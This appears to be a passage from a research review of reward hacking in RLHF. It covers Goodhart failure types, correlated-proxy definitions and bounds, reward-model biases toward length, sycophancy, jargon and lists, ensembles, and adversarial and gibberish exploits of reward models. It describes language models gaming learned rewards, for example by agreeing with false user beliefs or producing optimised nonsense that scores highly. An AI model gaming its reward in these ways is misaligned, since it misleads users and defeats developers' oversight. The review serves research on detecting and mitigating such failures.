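In an invented example, an answer contains content q and padding p, with q + p at most 1. True value is q, and the reward model's score is q + 2p. Starting from an empty answer, the steepest path up the score adds two units of padding for every unit of content until the answer is full, at q = 1/3. After that, the score can rise only by replacing content with padding, so true value falls back to zero. There is no noise, the relation between score and content never changes, and content earns a positive reward throughout. A fall in true value therefore does not by itself show that the reward model scored answers wrongly in an unfamiliar region.

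Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward rises and then falls in small artificial environments, such as grid worlds, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. This happened in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. That figure depends heavily on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

Manheim and Garrabrant offer another reason why length can cause two kinds of failure. They consider someone who overlooks a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Suppose length and quality each equal an answer's informativeness, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. Their correlation is 0.67 overall but zero among equally informative answers. If selection leaves only equally informative answers, length no longer predicts quality, and they say this case resembles extremal failure because the regime has changed. If the language model instead learns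 to add words, overlooking the shared cause leads to causal failure.

A developer could also train the model to be more informative, which would raise both length and quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a shared cause intervention. The remaining differences in length would predict quality less well, so further optimizing for length could do harm.

The failure caused by the stray weight can change category in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", named after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In their simple model, an agent rewarded on a metric changes something that affects the metric but was constant or unobserved when the incentive was designed. They class this as causal failure by metric manipulation, within their adversarial group. The property g fits that description if reinforcement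 learning teaches a model to produce it, but the failure is extremal if best-of-n only picks out rare answers that already contain it.

### Defining reward hacking by a correlation that breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking only for proxies that initially correlate with the true reward. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions (for a chatbot, prompts and answers) that a base policy produces. For a chatbot, the base policy is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

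One condition excludes a system trained on the exact opposite of the true reward. Such a system would do badly, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy, because its reward was never a reasonable stand-in. The other condition excludes disappointing results that are still at least as good as the base policy. Skalse and colleagues had earlier (2022) looked for proxies that could never be hacked and found that only the true reward, up to rescaling, qualified.

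Laidlaw and colleagues' clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. Cars optimised for average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the main road flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it were stuck indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In their language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and optimising a smaller one without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. They left out the usual comparison with a policy trained on the true reward because they found that enough optimisation could hack the larger model too.

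In the worked model, only the overshoot case meets this definition. The score is a correlated proxy in every case, but selection raises V to 1.8, while padding and the stray weight leave it at 0, the base policy's average. Padding would also meet the definition if it crowded out content. The definition refers only to the whole proxy, so it doesn't distinguish an exploited predictor from an exploited stray weight.

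The definition also leads to a guarantee. For a policy that never gives an answer the base policy could not give,

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here ΔV and ΔS are the gains in true reward and proxy score over the base policy, and the σ's are the standard deviations of those two quantities under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the average ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, taken over the new policy's answers, minus 1.

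The bound can distinguish selection from padding without access to V, as long as r is known. If selection raises the average f by 0.1, true value rises by 0.06 and the bound guarantees a rise of 0.033. If padding raises the average f by the same amount, true value doesn't change and the bound is just below zero, because padding moves the answers further from the base policy. The guarantee is only useful near the base policy. Even for pure selection, the bound no longer guarantees an improvement once the average f has risen by about 0.9 standard deviations, although V keeps rising well beyond that. For the stray weight, there is no finite bound, because the base policy never produces g = 10.

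Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty based on chi-squared divergence instead of the usual KL penalty. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself minus one. An answer that became 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in KL divergence and 999 in chi-squared divergence. In the language-model test, the chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the KL penalty and 16.37 for the base policy. The standard deviation across five KL runs was 0.27, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. The comparison also used the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, and a developer would not know the true reward.

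Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but refuse to settle on one true reward. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, which they call the reference policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With both rewards rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the worst case for a given policy is

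$$r\,\Delta S - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\Delta S)^2}$$

The new term, (ΔS)², removes the part of the divergence that the gain in score requires. In the worked model, it raises selection's guaranteed gain from 0.033 to 0.054, close to the actual gain of 0.06. For padding, the guaranteed gain stays just below zero.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the correlation doesn't constrain the reward in regions the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. This applies to g. They found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still entered such regions because the network that estimates the divergence had too little training, and that training it for longer reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues' own method did better in the worst case across their test environments. It still needs a value for r, which a developer can only estimate.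 For the language-model test, they chose 0.4 by comparing worst-case results across several values.

One version of the method comes closer to examining single features. It assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights that would hurt the policy most, which shows a developer where the proxy is vulnerable. Its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training. Liu and colleagues did not run this version on language models, because each reward model there returns only a single score, with no list of features to weight.

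## Do the exploited features predict human preferences on new data?

For a feature people can identify, such as length or flattery, researchers can count how often raters chose the answer with more of it. If the rate is reliably above 50% on comparisons outside the reward model's training set, the feature predicts raters' choices on new data. This doesn't show whether the feature goes with better answers, or whether the reward model relies on it more than those choices justify.

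Comparing how often a reward model and human raters favor a feature can overstate the model's excess reliance on it. Suppose raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer answer should then score 0.41 points higher. A reward model that has learned exactly this difference will score the longer answer higher every time, so its 100% would look like a large bias next to the raters' 60%, even though the model has made no error. A fairer test is whether the reward model could rely on the feature less and still predict new choices equally well.

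### Answer length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three public preference datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open questions, judged by human raters. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question-and-answer sites, where upvotes decide the winner. RLCD has 40,000 pairs that a language model wrote under instructions to be more or less helpful, and those instructions decide the winner. On each dataset, the team tested the rule that the longer answer wins. This rule can't overfit because it has no parameters to fit.

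| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of its scores with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation if it used length as well as possible | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With 19,600 comparisons, chance would typically move the WebGPT figure by about 0.4 points, so 55.7% is a weak signal but a real one.

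The last row comes from a calculation, not from the paper. Assume that the raters' underlying preference, the score and the length are jointly normal. A predictor that picks the winner with probability p then has a correlation of sin(π(p − ½)) with the underlying preference. If the reward model combines length with everything else it knows in the best possible way, the correlation between its score and length is

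$$\frac{\sin\big(\pi(p_{\text{length}} - \tfrac12)\big)}{\sin\big(\pi(p_{\text{score}} - \tfrac12)\big)}$$

For WebGPT this is 0.178/0.354, or 0.50. The measured correlation is well above this ratio on WebGPT and RLCD, but only slightly above it on Stack. The comparison is rough because Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation within sets of eight generated answers to the same prompt, not on the answers that raters compared. They also found that the reward models gave nearly equal scores to both answers in most training pairs, and that their confident predictions, including most of the confidently wrong ones, favored the longer answer.

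It is harder to establish whether longer answers are better. Singhal and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated judges instead of humans, and the judges were built on OpenAI's models, which may favour length themselves. In one test they drew eight answers from the fine-tuned language model and kept the longest. It beat an ordinary answer 48% of the time on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 52% on RLCD, and only the Stack result differed significantly from 50%. So on WebGPT and RLCD the judges did not prefer the longest answer significantly more often, although length had predicted the winners in the training comparisons.

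Training the language model to write longer answers worked better than picking long ones. The team replaced the reward model with a formula that only measured how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting language models beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after training on the learned reward. On WebGPT the length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens, while the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 and had won only 48% of the time. When the team removed the KL penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%. They think the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the language model has to add length by describing more. Rewarding length therefore doesn't always lead to padding, and whether the causal kind of failure occurs depends on how the language model learns to write longer answers.

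The learned reward models gave reinforcement learning little to optimise besides length. Training lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training, the gain in reward was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT and 27% on RLCD. On Stack it was 53%, probably because those answers were already close to the length limit.

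### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with a user is often right, but researchers call agreement or praise sycophancy when it comes at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 mark how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice with the others held fixed.

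The regression, which used a short list of features that people can name, predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%). In this dataset, that leaves less room for useful patterns that people can't see than in the image experiments, although the two predictors may have been right about different pairs.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the effect was small. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. This was also true of assertiveness, the named feature closest to a confident tone. Raters also favored truthful answers.

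Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment, so an answer that agreed with the user would be false. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates how much agreement alone raised the score, because the plain corrections gave no details, while the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related reward model. Helpful corrections, which explained why the user was wrong, usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time. Similarly, crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up generally preferred the helpful corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

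A reward model could therefore weigh agreement exactly as raters do and still push a language model towards false answers. More labels of the same type might not help. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

Agreement may also predict choices because it is sometimes warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. In those comparisons, agreement correlated with true value as well as with the preference label. Agreement becomes an exploit, a causal Goodhart failure, when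 a language model learns to agree whether or not the user is right.

### Formatting, jargon and tone

In ordinary comparisons, an answer with more headings or technical words usually differs from its rival in other ways too, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) changed one feature at a time. A language model rewrote each answer to make it longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote that version to produce the other answer in the pair, so that both showed the effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The paper compared their majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

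Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human verdicts and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, but the signs are opposite. On average, people tended to prefer responses with less of a feature, while the models tended to choose those with more. Noise in the human verdicts would shrink a correlation towards zero without changing its sign, so noise alone can't explain the gap.

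The average hides large differences between features.

**Lists.** In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, when only one answer was structured as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. On the altered pairs, raters and reward models favoured the list version about equally often, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models accurately learned the raters' preference for lists, but we can't tell from the human verdicts whether the lists made the answers any better.

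**Jargon.** When only one answer had jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. If the answers differed in this way in 500 of the 2,500 comparisons, 54.4% would be only about two standard errors above an even split. On altered pairs, where jargon came without extra expertise, it correlated less with human verdicts than it did in the training data. The reward models still favoured it and disagreed with people on more than half of these pairs. Of the five features, jargon comes closest to a brittle pattern, since it had some predictive value in the data and lost it when only jargon changed.

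**Vagueness.** Reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, but vagueness correlated with human choices about as much in the training data as on the altered pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues single out lists and jargon, not vagueness, as features that raters had favoured in training. The reward models' preference for vague answers therefore looks more like an error with no pattern behind it, or a side effect of some other feature they had learned.

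**Flattery.** The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, so in this study they gave flattery no excess weight overall. But on 40.6% of pairs, they disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random with even odds. Language models prompted to act as judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

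With 100 pairs per feature, each disagreement rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points from sampling alone. Some disagreement is also unavoidable. If each rater matches the general opinion 70% of the time, a majority of three will depart from it 22% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would appear to disagree that often. Raters could also declare a tie, which the paper's formula counts as a vote against the altered answer. This may overstate how much people disliked the features.

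Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured which features raise a reward model's score. They call helpfulness and harmlessness target features, because developers want to reward them, and call 17 others, including eloquence and positive sentiment, spoiler features. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in all 160,800 pairs of an hh-rlhf dataset for these features. A regression then estimated each feature's imprint, which is the number of points it adds to the score with the others held fixed.

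The team compared two versions of a reward model with 435 million parameters, one trained on three preference datasets and the other on those three plus hh-rlhf.

| Feature | Imprint without hh-rlhf | Imprint with hh-rlhf | Predicted chance of beating an otherwise equal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 | 30%, then 89% |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 | 80%, then 69% |

The last column converts the imprints with the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on hh-rlhf taught the model to reward harmlessness and reduced its reward for eloquence, so the bias towards eloquence came from earlier training and not from the hh-rlhf raters. Even the reduced imprint implies a 19-point advantage for eloquence, three times the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature on the helpfulness part of the same dataset. The two studies used different features and labelling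 models, so this is only weak evidence that the model gives eloquence too much weight. SEAL can't confirm it, because its regression explains the model's scores and not the raters' choices.

Revel and colleagues also changed the tone of about 1,600 pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive.

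The reward model's 74% agreement was on its training pairs, so it was far from fitting every label, and the overfitting in Nakkiran's toy dataset doesn't describe it. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training on hh-rlhf, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times. Either many of those labels are wrong or the two models share a bias, and SEAL has no independent measure of true value that could show which.

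### Misleading correlations without biased raters

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even when every label is right. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots. Causal confusion means learning a feature that correlates with the goal instead of one that determines it. A program with access to the true reward chose the better of two attempts at a task, and the team trained a reward model on 52,326 of these choices. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

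| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward scored the failing robot above the successful one, so the failure came from the reward rather than from the search for a good policy.

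In the reaching task, attempts with fast-moving joints had scored slightly better in the training data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin, much faster than in any training attempt. The failure is causal because spinning doesn't bring the arm to the target, and also extremal because the speeds were outside the training range. The feeding task shows an extremal failure of the model-insufficiency type. Its reward model had learned the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Most attempts approached from the front, where the two measures agree, but the learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

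Hiding relevant information from the reward model made the problem worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded 4% of the time instead of 97%. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. A reward model for text that cannot check facts may be in a similar position, since truth affects the label but the model's input contains only wording that correlates with truth. This is an analogy, and the robot experiments used small networks with a few dozen measurements as inputs.

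### What removing a feature costs

If an exploited feature was a real predictor, a reward model that ignores it should predict raters' preferences less accurately. Singhal and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the influence of length. Balancing discards comparisons until the longer answer wins half the time at each length difference. Truncation keeps only the comparisons on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the data. Random pairing adds comparisons in which the rejected answer to a question is ranked above the preferred answer to an unrelated question. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, with the correlation between score and length in brackets.

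| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% (0.72) | 70% (0.55) | 80% (0.67) |
| Balanced | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Truncated | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |
| With random pairing | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80% (0.43) |

Balancing lowered accuracy on every dataset, as the brittle-pattern view predicts, but the loss is too large to come from length alone. In the jointly normal model, removing everything related to length from an ideal score would reduce accuracy to about 59.9% on WebGPT and 66.9% on Stack, and the balanced reward models scored 7 and 5 points below those figures. Balancing also discards data, including at least 11% of the WebGPT comparisons, and may remove the easy examples from which the network learns fastest. On RLCD, the scores stayed almost as closely related to length as before, so the drop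 there is little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by removing it.

Random pairing cut the correlation with length by about half on WebGPT and by about a third on the other two datasets, while accuracy stayed the same or rose, so some of the reliance on length was unnecessary. Singhal and colleagues didn't design the method to counter length, but it probably does so directly, because preferred answers tend to be longer and the winner in each added comparison therefore tends to be the shorter answer.

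*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models use the question by giving them two similar questions with different correct answers. Models with 7 billion parameters scored the matching answer higher only 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. The questions were deliberately hard to tell apart, and the human figure comes from three of the paper's authors judging 100 examples. Still, a score that hardly depends on the question must depend on properties of the answer alone, such as its length.

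To train a feature out of the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and continued training the models on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their scores on RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, were essentially unchanged. But Bharadwaj and colleagues call RewardBench a coarse measure, and it is not a sample of new choices by the same raters, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

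The results for individual features are more informative than the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, which reward models had favoured without support from the human verdicts. For length it fell by 3.4 points. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which people did favour, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These increases are small for 100 pairs, but they are in the direction expected if removing a shared preference reduces accuracy and removing an unsupported one improves it.

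In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed the measurements that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds. Accuracy on new pairs rose slightly and the robot did far better. This doesn't contradict the prediction, because the reward model still received every measurement that determined the true reward, so the correlated ones that were removed had added no information. Removing a feature lowers accuracy only if it carries information that the model can't get elsewhere.

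High accuracy on new pairs also did not guarantee a good reward. Tien and colleagues found that a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than one trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy. When they simulated raters who chose partly at random, or who skipped pairs in which both attempts were bad, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the robots did much worse.

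Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of the Claude 2 reward model by inserting, before each conversation, a user's request for truthful answers and a reply agreeing to give them. In best-of-n with up to 32 answers, this version consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the original did. They also drew 4,096 answers to each misconception from a language model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the original reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always prefers a truthful answer. So in roughly half of these cases, the 4,096 answers included a truthful one, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

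## Do exploits transfer between reward models, and do they need meaningful text?

Researchers can compare known features such as length, lists and agreement with raters' choices one at a time. For exploits that nobody has identified, they can test indirectly by checking whether a second reward model also gives a high score to an answer that exploits the first. The brittle-pattern view predicts that it usually will, and the accident view predicts that it usually won't.

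### What averaging several reward models removes

For *Helping or Herding?*, researchers at Google pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. They changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text that each copy saw. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times per task, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on held-out data. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

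The team then sampled 64 summaries of each post, kept the one that a given reward model scored highest, and had the other models score it. The table shows how much higher it scored than an ordinary summary for the largest models.

| Scored by | Gain in score | Share of the chooser's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 2.21 | 100% |
| Models with the same pretraining seed | 1.96 | 89% |
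| Models with a different pretraining seed | 1.68 | 76% |

About a quarter of the gain was therefore specific to the model that chose the summaries, split almost evenly between its fine-tuning and its pretraining. The rest combines true quality with any errors that all the models share, and the scores alone don't show how much comes from each. Two models with the same pretraining seed chose the same summary out of 64 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining seeds and under 2% by chance. Reinforcement learning then made the models disagree more about the new answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining seeds differed.

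An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, usually by averaging them. Suppose that model i gives an answer the score V + C + eᵢ, where V is true value, C is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is an error peculiar to model i. If these errors are independent, the average over m models has an error variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{m}$$

In the earlier regressional example, each extra point of score predicted 0.80 extra points of true value. If the models share half of the noise variance, averaging five of them raises this figure to 0.87, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.89. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove the shared noise C either, because C is the same in every model's score.

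*Helping or Herding?* tested five-member ensembles by how often a larger reward model scored their best-of-64 summary above an unselected one. Summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of the time, those chosen by an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds 90.0%. Under reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced the damage from overoptimisation but did not always prevent it. In a dialogue task with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty lowered the larger model's score for the answers from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble.

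Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, but they used a gold reward model in place of human raters. This may make ensembles look better than they are, because whatever the gold model rewards counts as true value, including any error it shares with the models trained on its choices.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that combines specialised sub-networks, one approach gives each member its own final layer on top of a single shared network. Another gives each member its own small set of changes to the shared weights, and a comparison found this more effective against reward hacking. A third averages the weights of several reward models into one. These approaches need fewer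 resources because the members start from the same pretrained model, but the T5 experiments suggest that this also removes the more useful source of variety.

### Errors that every member shares

The T5 ensembles did not stop five exploits that the team had identified by hand. After reinforcement learning on the dialogue task, about half of the answers were lists, both with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. List format therefore had no overall correlation with raters' choices and was not a useful feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. It could still have predicted preference for some types of question and rejection for others. But the simplest interpretation is that reward models with different pretraining seeds shared an exploit that they had not learned from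 a pattern in the preference data.

Two more exploits appeared in the Reddit summaries, which doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original posts. In this case, preferred summaries in the comparison data were slightly longer and copied slightly more than rejected ones, but reinforcement learning increased both features far beyond anything in that data.

The remaining two came from reward models trained to check whether a summary of a news article is consistent with the article. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, so these reward models may well have scored consistency correctly. If so, the mistake was treating consistency as the whole goal.

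Because shared exploits have such different origins, transfer is weak evidence for the brittle-pattern view. The researchers explain transfer by arguing that reinforcement learning moves answers far from the training data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. The larger T5 reward model that the team used as a judge could share these errors, since it had learned from the same preference data as the models under test. The team found more reward hacking when they instead prompted Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen those data, to compare answers.

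### Pretraining or preference data?

Varying the pretraining seed doesn't rule out pretraining as the source of a shared error, since all the T5 copies had the same architecture and were trained on samples of the same corpus. Reward models built on different companies' language models are a better comparison.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored the words in its vocabulary as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. In two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based one gave its top score to "Freedom" and the Gemma-based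 one to "Love". The same split appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave these words before any preference training.

The team then trained its own reward models on both, with identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000, and even then a gap remained between these models and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. One-word answers are very different from the exploits that reinforcement learning finds, but the results show that a reward model can have preferences that its raters never expressed.

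Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, found errors that depend on the preference data instead. They built reward models from seven pretrained models, using upvotes from a legal-advice forum as preferences, and added short statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of answers. The Llama 2 version chose an answer with that statement over the identical answer without it 98.8% of the time. Adding it to the wrong answer in each pair lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

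Before this training, the pretrained models leaned in different directions when prompted to compare such answers. Afterwards they leaned the same way, and the same thing happened with data from other forums. On hh-rlhf, where the answers are machine-written, the reward models mostly favoured answers with no added phrase. The direction of the bias therefore depended on the dataset, but Kumar and colleagues did not identify which pattern in the data caused it.

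Which exploits two reward models share is therefore informative only if one knows what else they share.

| What the two reward models have in common | Possible sources of an exploit that works on both |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model and comparisons | Anything except the randomness of fine-tuning |
| Pretrained model only | Pretraining, or habits common to both groups of raters |
| Comparisons only | The comparisons, or text that both pretrained models had read |
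| Neither | Widely read text, or habits common to most raters |

The third row comes closest to isolating patterns in the preference data. Most ensembles belong in the first.

### Answers on which reward models disagree

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for exploits that don't transfer. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above ordinary answers and another scored very low. They attacked three top-ranked reward models this way, then asked people and two language models to compare answers that the attacked model had ranked. The table shows how often each judge found the higher-scoring answer worse.

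| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion, built on Llama | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The Llama judge disagreed sharply with people only about the reward model that was also built on Llama. An error that both models inherited from pretraining would explain this, but one case is weak evidence.

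Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. Attacks involving the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other.

The search partly guaranteed this result, so it is weaker support for the accident view than it seems. The search against the 340-billion model used the 70-billion model as its second reward model, so the training discouraged any answer that the 70-billion model scored highly. Nakkiran's image attacks avoided shared patterns in a similar way. The attacks on the 70-billion model are better evidence, because they failed against the 340-billion model even though that search used a different second model.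 Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models score highly.

In a synthetic version of the experiment, the two reward models shared the same pretrained model and the same comparisons, and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data. For all 128 test prompts, the search found an answer that the attacked model scored above average but whose gold score was about two standard deviations or more below average. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the score alone produced such an answer for only 1.3% of prompts, even when run three times longer than was optimal. Its answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Flaws specific to one training run therefore seem easy to find with a deliberate search, but ordinary training of this length seems to exploit them much less often.

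In the same setting, disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of only −0.05 with the gold score among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among answers from the search, where disagreement was much larger. Penalizing disagreement may therefore add noise for ordinary answers and help only with extreme ones.

Bukharin and colleagues also tested the accident view by adding about 1,000 of the exploits to the training comparisons as rejected answers and retraining the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found exploits. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training, so removing the exploits did not measurably reduce accuracy. This evidence is limited because the team also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to keep. Adding more exploits made the language models trained on the reward worse, possibly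 because the exploits were too similar.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Most of the exploits described so far are at least recognisable as language, but *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* studies exploits that are not. The researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward model's score as the only feedback and no KL penalty, in a set-up that turned its answers into meaningless text. Their main target was a Llama-based reward model from Skywork with 8 billion parameters, ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and they also attacked a Qwen-based model from the same series. The table gives mean scores on 100 prompts, with eight outputs per prompt for each kind of gibberish.

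| Answers | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Optimised gibberish, first variant | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, second variant | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Random token strings | −3.42 | −7.94 |

The gibberish answers consisted of fragments in several languages, pieces of code and repeated strings. The Llama-based model scored 97.6% of them in the first variant, and all 800 in the second, above the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. If we take the scores literally, a 16-point lead under the Bradley–Terry formula means that a rater would choose the GPT-5 answer about once in ten million comparisons.

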